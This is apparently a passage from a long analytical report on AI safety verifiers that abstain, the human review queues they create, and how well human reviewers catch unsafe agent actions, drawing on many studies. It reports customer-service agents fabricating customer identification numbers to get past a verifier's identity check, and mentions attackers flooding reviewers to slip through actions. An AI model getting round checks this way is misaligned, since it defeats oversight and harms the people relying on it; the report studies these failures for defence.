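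Twelve language models could answer "uncertain", but each gave a verdict on at least 97% of the references. Their error rates justified abstaining more often. DeepSeek-V3.2 decided nearly every case and wrongly flagged 70% of the genuine references. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5% of the genuine references but passed more than half of the faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3 also rarely used its option to abstain, ASK, when Chen and colleagues tested it as a guard for agents.

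Most models also flagged recent references instead of answering "uncertain". That would often have been the right answer, because a model's training data doesn't include papers that appeared after its training ended. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in the main test, but 76% of genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025.

Kim and colleagues found that reminding the models of their training cutoff reduced these false rejects, mostly because the models then abstained. Abstaining is better than wrongly calling a real paper fabricated, but someone else must then check which of the recent papers exist. In a separate test with 150 references, changing the wording of the prompt moved a model's false-reject rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. A model's rate with one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of its rate with another.

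### What a rule-based checker gained

The researchers also tested their own tool, bibtex-updater, which looks references up in databases and applies fixed rules. It abstained on 14% of the references, far more than any of the language models. They scored it once with its abstentions counted as "valid" and once without them:

| Scoring | Genuine references flagged | Faulty references missed |
|---|---|---|
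| Abstentions count as "valid" | 5.1% | 18.0% |
| Abstentions left out | 5.6% | 0.8% |

Abstaining greatly lowers the tool's rate of false accepts and leaves its rate of false rejects about the same. These percentages imply that the tool abstained on roughly 105 faulty references and 50 genuine ones. If it had accepted all of these, it would have passed about 109 faulty references instead of 4.

Those proportions would be very different in practice, because over half of the benchmark's references are faulty, whereas Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic rate for papers submitted to a conference. If the tool abstained on the same shares of faulty and genuine references as in the benchmark, it would leave about 100 of every 1,000 references undecided, and only three or four of those would be faulty. Checking the undecided references would still catch faulty ones that the tool would otherwise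 have passed, but it would take nearly 30 checks to find each one.

### Handing the undecided cases to a second model

A second model can take over some of these checks. When bibtex-updater left a reference undecided, Kim and colleagues passed it to a language model that could search databases itself. With GPT-5.1 as the second model, the combined system caught 97.4% of the faulty references and flagged 3.9% of the genuine ones. When GPT-5.1 handled every reference and could call bibtex-updater as a tool, it caught 98.0% of the faulty references but flagged 47% of the genuine ones.

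The difference came from how the model treated a failed search. No database covers every paper, but the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. In the cascade, it could not do this to references that the first stage had already confirmed. Kim and colleagues suggest that a checker should flag a reference only if several sources lack it or if its details are inconsistent, and treat a single failed search as a reason to abstain.

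The second model decided only about half of the references it received, and the cascade's figures count the rest as faulty. Those figures are also probably too favourable, because the researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The researchers treat bibtex-updater's results as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking.

Guan and colleagues tried the same approach on the 48 drawings on which fewer than two recognizers agreed. They passed these to GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, which read 20 correctly, got 7 wrong and left 21 unanswered. Coverage rose from 82% to 92%, and precision fell slightly, from 88.8% to 87.2%. In an earlier test on a different set, GPT-4o had recovered only 1 of 15 drawings.

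On the 48 disputed drawings, GPT-5.5 was right 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the recognizers' best guess. But it would not have been a good replacement for the recognizers, because where all four agreed, they were right 98% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 83%. The abstentions were useful here partly because they identified the cases where a different kind of model was more accurate. Jung and colleagues' cascade of language-model judges divides cases between models in a similar way.

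### Withholding half the verdicts for a modest gain

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers would like to use this text as a record of how the model reached its answer, but it can be unfaithful, meaning that the answer came from something the text never mentions, such as a hint in the question. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) built a detector for unfaithful reasoning that uses the model's internal activations and abstains on cases too unlike its training data. They tested it on nearly 15,000 chains of thought derived from 750 questions.

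SIFT abstained on 51% of them. Before the experiment, the researchers set a goal of certifying an error rate of at most 25% while deciding at least 60% of cases. They could certify that error rate only when deciding 50% of cases.

In the main table of error rates, SIFT gets 32.1% of its verdicts wrong when it decides every case and 20.3% wrong at 45% coverage. Out of 1,000 chains of thought, it would abstain on 550, withholding about 230 wrong verdicts and 320 right ones. Random abstention at the same rate would withhold about 177 wrong and 373 right. SIFT's signal therefore carries some information, but a perfect signal would let it decide 679 cases without any errors.

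The cases that SIFT decided were also easier. The chains of thought on which it abstained were longer on average, and three times as many involved a change of language. The model's final answer was correct in 48% of them, compared with 67% of those that SIFT decided. It would therefore be unfair to compare SIFT's results on the half it decided with another detector's results on all the cases. When Mohammad and colleagues compared SIFT with a simpler detector, both at 70% coverage, they found no statistically significant difference on a score that combines stability, sensitivity and coverage.

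Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. Its analysis of the drawbacks of abstaining gives SIFT an error rate of 15.2% at 50% coverage and the simpler detector 5.8% at full coverage. If both figures were right, there would be no reason to use SIFT, because it would make errors more than twice as often as a detector that never abstains. But a chart in the paper shows error rates of 7.7% for SIFT at 70% coverage and 11.0% for the simpler detector, while the main table gives SIFT 27.8% at 65% coverage.

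The simpler detector's 5.8% error rate is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with the detector's reported AUROC of 0.78 at telling faithful from unfaithful reasoning. With about 43% of the chains of thought unfaithful, any detector that got only 5.8% wrong would have an AUROC of at least 0.86, since its ROC curve would have to pass close to the error-free corner. The error rates in this paper are too inconsistent to show how much SIFT gains by abstaining.

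### A monitor with nothing to go on

Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026), in *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, report an even higher abstention rate and investigate where it came from. Their monitor examines snapshots of a Windows computer's memory for signs of malware. It combines three ingredients into a score between 0 and 1:

- a neural network's estimate of the probability of malware;
- a comparison between two further models, one of which measures how much the snapshot resembles infected machines and the other how much it resembles clean ones;
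- a risk score from fixed rules.

A score below 0.40 means "likely benign", and a score of 0.65 or more means "likely malicious". Snapshots that score in between go to an analyst. Several uncertainty gates can also override a verdict and send the snapshot to the analyst, for example if the network's output varies too much between repeated runs or the two resemblance scores are too close together.

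The monitor sent 42 of 43 snapshots (97.7%) to the analyst. To test whether the gates were too cautious, the researchers switched them all off. The monitor still sent 41 snapshots (95.3%) to the analyst, because their combined scores lay between 0.40 and 0.65, and it labelled the other two "anomalous unknown". With or without the gates, it never called a snapshot benign or malicious.

The scores bunched in the middle because the monitor could not distinguish infected machines from clean ones. Its models for the two groups gave nearly the same score to most snapshots, differing by less than 0.05 on 30 of the 43. The training data partly explain this. The fixed rules had flagged every supposedly clean snapshot as suspicious, and in one part of the data the clean machines showed slightly more signs of injected code than the infected ones, 11.7 on average against 10.9. Harmless programs, such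 as security software, may have triggered the rules, or some of the machines may not have been clean. Nobody had verified that they were, so the model had no reliable examples of a normal computer.

The full monitor made no false accepts only because it accepted no snapshots. Its abstentions hid the neural network's poor accuracy. On its own, the network gave a definite verdict on 41 snapshots and matched the label on 22 of them (54%), while calling all 41 malicious would have matched 25.

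A low abstention rate can be just as misleading. Chudasama and colleagues ran standard classifiers on a much larger public collection of 58,596 records. The classifiers sent only 0.09% of the records to review and got about 0.1% of the rest wrong. But a single feature, the average number of program libraries loaded per process, separated clean records from infected ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. The clean records seem to come from busier machines. The classifiers had probably learned to tell the machines apart rather than to detect malware, and might do badly on computers from elsewhere. No uncertainty gate would catch this, because a classifier relying on such a shortcut is confident and consistent.

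### Checking whether the withheld verdicts were worse

We can distinguish useful abstention from poor discrimination by finding out how the monitor would have decided the cases on which it abstained. The table shows this for the monitors above, based on their reported results. For bibtex-updater, we assume that the tool would have accepted every undecided reference.

| Monitor | Abstention rate | Error rate if it had decided those cases | Error rate on decided cases |
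|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical drawings, two of four agree | 18% | 90% | 11% |
| Chemical drawings, three of four agree | 48% | 52% | 1.5% |
| Chemical drawings, all four agree | 78% | 32% | 1.7% |
| bibtex-updater | 14% | 68% | 3% |
| SIFT, main table | 55% | 42% | 20% |

If a monitor abstained at random, the last two columns would be equal. They are far apart in the first four rows, so those monitors abstained mostly where they were prone to error. SIFT's columns differ by only a factor of two, and it still gets a fifth of its decided cases wrong even though it abstains on more than half of all cases.

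The comparison can flatter a monitor whose threshold is too strict. The row for unanimity looks good because it still includes the 48 drawings that hardly any recognizer got right, and those hide the 77 correct readings that the last step threw away. It is therefore worth looking separately at the cases that each stricter threshold removes. Removing a group of cases lowers the error rate of the remainder only if

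$$\text{error rate of the removed group} > \text{error rate before removing it}.$$

The system's error rate was 1.5% before removing the 78 drawings on which exactly three recognizers agreed. Those drawings had an error rate of 1.3%, so removing them could only slightly raise the error rate on the rest. Once a monitor reaches this point, further abstention reduces the number of errors only because the monitor gives fewer verdicts. A monitor like the one for memory snapshots is at this point from the start.

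If a monitor can't separate the cases, developers can improve the signal, as Guan and colleagues did by adding a fifth recognizer, or find out why it can't. Raising the threshold won't help. Averaging several separately trained models, Rabanser and Papernot's remedy for ranking errors, also made the detectors in the SIFT study more stable and helped them all about equally.

This check requires the right answers for the undecided cases. A benchmark includes them, but in deployment they are available only if someone investigates those cases and records the outcome.

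### When nobody resolves a stopped action

A monitor's error rate doesn't measure what happens to the agent's task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this with customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. A verifier checked each action against the company's rules and blocked those that broke them, such as changing an order before confirming the customer's identity. The agent then received the verifier's criticism and could try again. These blocks were rejections rather than abstentions, but an abstention also stops the action if nobody takes up the case, and the agent is equally stuck.

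The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, according to the paper's abstract, though the introduction gives 94% as a share of the conversations. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks without breaking a rule. Of the conversations with at least one intervention, 21% reached the customer's goal in the best case and almost none in the worst. In some of the conversations that reached the goal, the agent still broke a rule. The checks also at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

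Many of the agents that reached the goal had cheated, most often by making up a customer's identification number to get past the identity check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, cites the study as evidence that a blocked agent looks for another route to its goal.

The experiment supports that reading only in part, because after three rejections in the same turn, the verifier let the agent's last proposal run so that the conversation could continue. Sah and colleagues count any resulting violations as unsafe, so some of the violations they report come from this limit on rejections, not from the verifier mistaking an unsafe proposal for a safe one. A verifier that kept blocking would have prevented those violations and probably left even more tasks unfinished.

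The low completion rates may also be largely due to the agents, since both models were small (9 and 20 billion parameters) and each served as its own verifier. Conversations that needed an intervention were probably harder to begin with, so the low success rate after a block doesn't measure the effect of blocking alone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the certainty of the finding as very low, because nobody has independently replicated it.

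Stronger agents seem to handle denials better. OpenAI's snapshot contains few denials, and after most of them Codex found a safer way to continue. Otherwise it asked the user, which works only if the user is there to answer.

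## What does a high abstention rate do to the human review queue?

An action on which the verifier abstains usually has to wait for a person, and people can review only so many cases an hour. As the number of abstentions per hour approaches that limit, the delay grows much faster than the workload, as queueing theory predicts.

The arrival rate λ is the number of cases that reach the reviewers per hour, and the service rate μ is the number that one reviewer can finish per hour. With *c* reviewers, the utilization

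$$\rho = \frac{\lambda}{c\mu}$$

is the share of their time that they spend reviewing. If it reaches 1, the queue has no stable length.

Little's law connects the length of a queue with the delay. In any stable system, the average number of cases *L* equals the arrival rate times the average time *W* that a case spends there:

$$L = \lambda W.$$

If 100 cases arrive per hour and each waits six minutes on average, about ten are waiting at a typical moment.

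### Nine reviewers for a thousand actions an hour

Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions an hour, the verifier abstains on 10% of them, and a review takes five minutes on average. Each hour's 100 undecided cases take 500 minutes to review, so eight reviewers would be too few. Nine can handle 108 cases an hour, which makes their utilization 93%.

Cases still have to wait, because they arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. In the standard model with several reviewers, the Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new case finds everyone busy. With $a = \lambda/\mu$, it is

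$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}},$$

and the mean wait before a review begins is

$$W_q = \frac{C}{c\mu - \lambda}.$$

| Abstention rate | Cases per hour | Chance of waiting (nine reviewers) | Mean wait (nine reviewers) | Mean wait (ten reviewers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 31% | 0.7 min | 0.3 min |
| 9% | 90 | 51% | 1.7 min | 0.6 min |
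| 10% | 100 | 76% | 5.7 min | 1.5 min |
| 10.5% | 105 | 91% | 18 min | 2.4 min |
| 11% | 110 | 100% | grows without limit | 4.3 min |

Raising the abstention rate from 10% to 10.5% adds five cases an hour and triples the wait. The denominator of the formula is the reviewers' spare capacity, which falls from eight cases an hour to three. At 11%, the reviewers fall behind by an average of two cases an hour and never catch up. At a 10% abstention rate, adding a tenth reviewer cuts the wait by about three quarters.

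Limiting the reviewers' hours doesn't solve this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a review system with a cap on reviewing time, describes the backlog by

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + A_t - K),$$

where $A_t$ is the reviewing time that new cases need in a period and *K* is the cap. The reviewers never work more than *K* hours, but the backlog keeps growing if new cases need more than that on average.

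Verifier B from the first section, which abstained on 90% of actions and made no false accepts, would send 900 cases an hour to human review. Keeping up would take more than 75 reviewers. At 10% abstention, an agent that needs 50 checked actions would still stop about five times, for nearly 11 minutes each time including the review, and lose most of an hour.

The table relies on several assumptions:

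- Cases arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long.
- The reviewers are interchangeable and take no breaks.
- Every case stays in the queue until someone reviews it, and the agents go on proposing actions in the meantime.

Keeping nine people on duty around the clock takes about 38 full-time staff on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays. Many agents stop working while they wait for an answer, so a fixed number of such agents can't build up an endless backlog, but their output falls. If the verifier abstains on 20% of actions and the reviewers can clear 108 cases an hour, the agents can't get through more than 540 actions an hour, however fast they are.

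### Reviews that take much longer than average

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, drop the assumption about review times. They treat a team as a single server and use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula,

$$W_q = \frac{\lambda\, E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)},$$

where *S* is the time a task takes. Because the formula squares this time, one ten-hour task adds as much to $E[S^2]$ as a hundred one-hour tasks.

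In their example, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average and varies little. With AI assistance, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of the time an error gets past them and comes back as rework that takes more than two hours on average. The mean time per task falls from 1 hour to 0.85 hours. Yet if a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a longer mean wait with AI assistance, 42 minutes instead of 33. AI assistance shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the manual team is then so busy that the time saved matters more than the variability.

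A verifier may change the reviewers' workload in a similar way, since it decides the routine cases and leaves the difficult ones to them. Developers who time reviews of ordinary actions could then underestimate both the average review time and its spread. If deferred cases took six minutes rather than five, nine reviewers could handle only 90 an hour, and the queue at 10% abstention would grow without limit.

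Bartolucci and Vivo also derive how a reviewer should ration attention. The best policy is to check a draft only if its probability of containing an error exceeds

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K},$$

where θ is the cost of delaying everyone else in the queue, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that gets through. Congestion raises θ. In one calculation, they made risky drafts more common, and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. A reviewer following this policy would pass a draft with a 30% chance of error without checking it, at a time when such drafts were more frequent. These results come from a model with illustrative numbers, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not observe a team at work.

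### Abstentions that arrive together

The assumption that cases arrive independently may be the least realistic. If an update changes how an agent writes its commands, a verifier may suddenly abstain on thousands of them for the same reason. A new tool or a broken connection to a policy database could have the same effect.

Kingman's approximation, which Bartolucci and Vivo give for a single server, covers moderate clustering. It multiplies the wait by

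$$\frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2},$$

where $c_a^2$ and $c_s^2$ measure how much the gaps between arrivals and the service times vary. Both are 1 under the table's assumptions. If the gaps varied more, with $c_a^2 = 4$, and the same factor applied to several reviewers, which is a common rule of thumb, the wait at 10% abstention would rise from 5.7 minutes to about 14.

A sudden burst of abstentions is worse. Suppose an update doubles the abstention rate to 20% for one hour. The nine reviewers receive 200 cases and finish 108, which adds 92 to the backlog. Once the rate returns to 10%, they can clear only eight of these an hour, so they need more than 11 hours to recover. Ten reviewers would need about four hours. The abstention rate for the whole week would be 10.06%, so the problem would not show up in a weekly average.

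Waymo's driverless taxis produced a burst like this on December 20, 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

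In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and that response times lengthened. Cars wait until an agent answers, so some stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 vehicles that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of these stops, so not all of them involved dark signals.

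Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

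Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer of them. An AI verifier could use the same approach when many abstentions share a cause. A single decision about a new tool might settle hundreds of cases, although a wrong one would produce hundreds of errors.

### What deployed systems reveal about their queues

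According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, and at most 1.8 minutes of agents' time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

These figures aren't enough to calculate the agents' utilization, which also depends on how often the cars request help. For its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies how often that happens, and all seven refused to answer.

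OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced far less work for people. IT Brief UK reported that the system monitored tens of millions of the agents' work records over five months and sent human investigators about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 83 hours to review, though a real investigation probably takes longer. These were alerts about suspicious behaviour, not abstentions. The low number kept the queue short, but it doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed.

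With coding agents, the reviewer is often the user. Claude Code's older default was to ask the user to approve every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that this review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. If a user runs five agents, four may be idle while the user reads the fifth one's request.

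None of these sources reports an arrival rate, a review time and a waiting time for the same queue, and testing the formulas would require all three.

### Letting the backlog move the threshold

If reviewers can't keep up, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers, none of which changes the verifier's threshold.

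Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, let the threshold change instead. In their model, each task has a risk score *s*, and the system sends it to a person if

$$c_{\text{auto}}(s,\theta) \ge c_h + V(q+1,\theta) - V(q,\theta).$$

The left side is the expected cost of letting the machine decide, which depends on the machine's current reliability θ. On the right, $c_h$ is the cost of a review, and $V(q,\theta)$ is the expected future cost with *q* cases in the queue. The difference between the two values of *V* is the expected future cost of making the queue one case longer.

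Wang and Rachev prove that this difference grows with the backlog, so a busy system should send only riskier tasks to people. When the machine becomes less reliable, the system should send them more tasks, provided that the added harm from errors outweighs the added congestion. They also show that no threshold can control both the errors and the queue if the tasks that are too risky to automate need more reviewing, on average, than the staff can provide.

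If a safety verifier's threshold for abstaining rises with the backlog, the verifier has to decide cases on which it would otherwise abstain. Accepting them could produce false accepts just when reviewers are busiest. Rejecting them would avoid this but block more safe work.

Wang and Rachev tested their policy only in a simulation, with reviewers who never make mistakes.

| Policy | Average total cost | Average number of cases in queue | Severe error rate |
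|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.4 | 0.22 | 40.9% |
| Responds to backlog only | 27.0 | 5.78 | 4.7% |
| Responds to backlog and reliability | 26.1 | 6.14 | 2.5% |

Nearly all of the saving seems to come from responding to the backlog, but the fixed threshold is a weak comparison. A queue of 0.22 cases, including those under review, implies by Little's law that only about 3% of tasks reached the reviewers, who were idle more than 95% of the time. The paper gives their capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five reviewers handling 1.2 tasks a minute each would have a capacity of 6.

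With the paper's cost functions and a capacity of 6, a fixed threshold that sent half the tasks to people would cost about 22 per minute. If the table's costs are also per minute, as the other figures suggest, this threshold would cost less than the policy the paper calls optimal. The simulation's estimate of a 55% saving is not reliable, but the proofs about how the threshold should move don't depend on the simulation.

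### When nobody answers in time

Some decisions have a deadline. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents that use tools, compares the Erlang C wait with an action's reversibility window, the time within which the action can still be undone without growing costs. If the mean wait is longer, human review is too slow for that kind of action. The system must deny any action that nobody can review in time. In one example, it denies a purchase order of €50,000 or more if no manager reviews it within 600 seconds.

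Comparing the window with the mean wait is too lenient, because many cases wait longer than average. The same model gives

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = C\,e^{-(c\mu-\lambda)t}.$$

At 10% abstention with nine reviewers, the mean wait of 5.7 minutes is well within a ten-minute window. But 20% of cases wait more than ten minutes for a review to begin, and 43% have no decision after ten minutes, since the review takes time as well. A tenth reviewer lowers these figures to 2% and 21%. (The calculation keeps late cases in the queue. Removing them at the deadline would shorten the wait for the others.)

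One of Besanson's remedies is to tighten the rule for escalating cases, which, according to the paper, increases the arrival rate. This can help only if it brings cases to the reviewers earlier, while there is more time left. Another remedy is an agent that knows the rules when it plans, so it proposes fewer actions that need review. Halving the arrivals in the nine-reviewer example would cut the mean wait to about two seconds.

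Besanson's experiment, a simulation of purchasing decisions, put little load on the review queue. About 160 of every 1,000 orders went to two operators, who spent six minutes on each order and were busy 42% of the time. By the formula, an order would wait an average of 1.3 minutes for review.

Denying is one of four things a system can do when time runs out:

| On timeout | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
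| Deny | The action does not run | Safe work is lost |
| Allow | The action runs without review | False accepts increase with the load |
| Wait | The action stays suspended | The backlog and delay keep growing |
| Ask another model | A second verifier decides or abstains | The second verifier's errors |

Suppose the abstention rate stays at 20%, so that the nine reviewers can handle only 108 of the 200 cases that arrive each hour. The system then blocks at least 92 unreviewed actions an hour under a deny rule, or runs them under an allow rule. If 5% of those actions are unsafe, as among verifier B's undecided cases, the allow rule lets four or five unsafe actions run every hour, although the verifier has accepted none. An attacker could exploit this by causing abstentions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a related attack, in which a flood of requests tires a reviewer into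 approving a malicious one.

Denial is the safer default only if doing nothing is safe. An unsent purchase order can usually wait, but a car that stops in an intersection is a hazard. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over, if they can't communicate with a remote assistant in time. The vehicle must then be able to pull over without help.

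Coding agents can often wait more safely. According to *Auto Mode*, a third-party guide to Claude Code, a developer's own check can return "defer", which pauses an unattended session until someone resumes it. The files may have changed by then, so the action may need a fresh check. Repeated blocks, however, end an unattended session because nobody is there to approve anything, according to BestHub's *Claude Code Auto Mode Eliminates Manual Approvals*.

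Sending cases to another model keeps the ones it decides out of the human queue. Auto mode does this with decisions that used to go to the user, and Anthropic reports that the auto mode classifier matched or outperformed developers' own approvals on safety. In the citation-checking cascade described earlier, the second model decided about half of the cases it received. A second model that did the same here would cut the nine reviewers' load from 100 cases an hour to about 50. Any unsafe action it accepted would count as a false accept by the whole system, and the cases left for people would probably take longer to review.

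## How well do people judge the cases a verifier hands over?

An unsafe action does the same damage whether the verifier accepts it or a reviewer approves it after a deferral. The false accepts of the whole system therefore have two parts:

$$F_{\text{system}} = F_{\text{verifier}} + U \times m,$$

where *U* is the number of unsafe cases that the verifier defers and *m* is the reviewers' miss rate, the share of those cases that they approve.

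In the 1,000-action example, Verifier B made no false accepts and left 45 unsafe actions undecided. If reviewers approve 20% of these, the system makes 9 false accepts, compared with 10 for Verifier A alone. At five minutes each, reviewing B's 900 undecided actions would take 75 hours and prevent one false accept. If reviewers approve more than 22% of the unsafe actions, B with reviewers makes more false accepts than A alone.

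Reviewers also refuse some safe actions. B's reviewers received 855 safe actions, and if they refused over 7% of them, they would block more safe actions than the 60 that A wrongly blocked.

### Miss rates when people approve agents' actions

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers approved it 86.4% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. (Anthropic published these figures when it made auto mode the default.)

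In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions in a day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group decided whether to allow each action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participants.

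In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and then asked to send the file to the auditor. That request looks harmless without the history. Some volunteers saw only a short description of the action. Others also saw the user's instructions and a statement of what the action would do, given the earlier steps.

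The table applies each miss rate to B's 45 undecided unsafe actions.

| Reviewers | Unsafe share of requests | Unsafe requests approved | False accepts out of B's 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | One planted per session | 86.4% | 39 |
| Yan, asked about every action | 7 of 18 | 40.3% | 18 |
| Yan, asked when a model escalated | 7 of 10 | 46.1% | 21 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half | 55.0% | 25 |
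| Hossain and colleagues, statement of consequences | Half | 24.2% | 11 |

Every row is worse than A's 10. The true rates for professional reviewers may well be lower, since nobody in these experiments had real data to lose. One of Yan's overreaching actions is an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Most people approved it, and many users would welcome it. Without that call, the two rates are 32% and 40%.

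### Cases that are hard for people too

The formula uses the miss rate on deferred cases, which may be higher than the miss rate on unsafe cases in general. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a model that checks whether wildlife camera photographs contain an animal. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it decided, but its best guess was right on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

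People found the deferred images hard as well. The volunteers who originally labelled the collection were individually right about 96% of the time. In the experiment, 198 people recruited online got only 58.4% of deferred images right when they had no information about the AI, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the drop comes from the design, since the participants had little practice and the researchers chose the images so that the model was wrong on half of them. But the images the model got wrong were also harder for people, who got 50.5% of them right, compared with 66.3% of those the model got right.

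Anthropic's experiment shows a similar overlap. The testers caught 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). Having these testers review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Turan had three language-model personas label 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Personas are a weak substitute for people, but if human reviewers differ as much, the miss rate will depend on whose labels we use.

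### Hazards that seldom turn up

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly through visual search, in which people look for a particular object in a picture. When targets appear less often, people miss a larger share of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which this change alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

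A meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on how people search pictures for targets. Each compared a condition where 1% to 30% of pictures contained a target with one where about half did. People distinguished targets from other objects equally well in both conditions, but they required more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias.

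This shift is hard to notice because it can improve a reviewer's overall accuracy. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of unsafe actions and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, then starts to demand more evidence before refusing. In the standard model, which assumes normally distributed evidence, a change large enough to raise the miss rate to 35% cuts wrong refusals to 1.5%. On B's 900 undecided actions, total errors fall from 90 to about 28, while unsafe approvals rise from four or five to 16.

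How often reviewers meet a hazard depends partly on the verifier. Only 5% of B's undecided actions are unsafe. If a verifier deferred just 100 actions, including the same 45 unsafe ones, 45% of the reviewers' queue would be unsafe. That should help them stay alert and save them most of the work. Yan's second group saw a higher proportion of hazards than the first and did no better, but hazards were common in both queues, so the experiment doesn't test how rarity affects reviewers.

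We don't know how far the search results carry over to reviewing AI actions. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists, or between types of image, which is some evidence that the results generalise. But the shift was larger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right, and in some tasks, such as matching unfamiliar faces or spotting road hazards, it appeared only with such feedback. Reviewers of AI actions often never learn that something they approved was unsafe.

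When people sort items into categories without feedback, they can start to include milder cases in a rare category. Judging a single command resembles sorting, while reading a long log for one suspicious step resembles search. We would need studies of people reviewing agents' actions to know the size of the effect and, for some reviews, even its direction.

### Approval as a habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% if 2% of requests were unsafe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and that difference is stronger evidence of carelessness with permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

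In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition seems to matter, but it can't be the main cause of the misses, since even fresh testers let through about five in six. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a visual search study with 60 participants, points to drifting attention as the main reason people overlook rare targets.

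Many users stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users of OpenAI's Codex allow every command that begins with "python", which can run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

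### Being told that the AI has deferred

Simulations of deferral often assume that people judge a deferred case as they would if no AI were involved. Bondi and colleagues tested this by varying what participants saw next to each image. Telling them the AI had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suggest that people took the message to mean the image was difficult and concentrated harder, though they didn't record how long people looked at each image.

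Showing the AI's guess had the opposite effect. On images where the model was wrong, people who saw its guess without being told that it had deferred were right 41.9% of the time, worse than chance. They followed the guess most when they were unsure.

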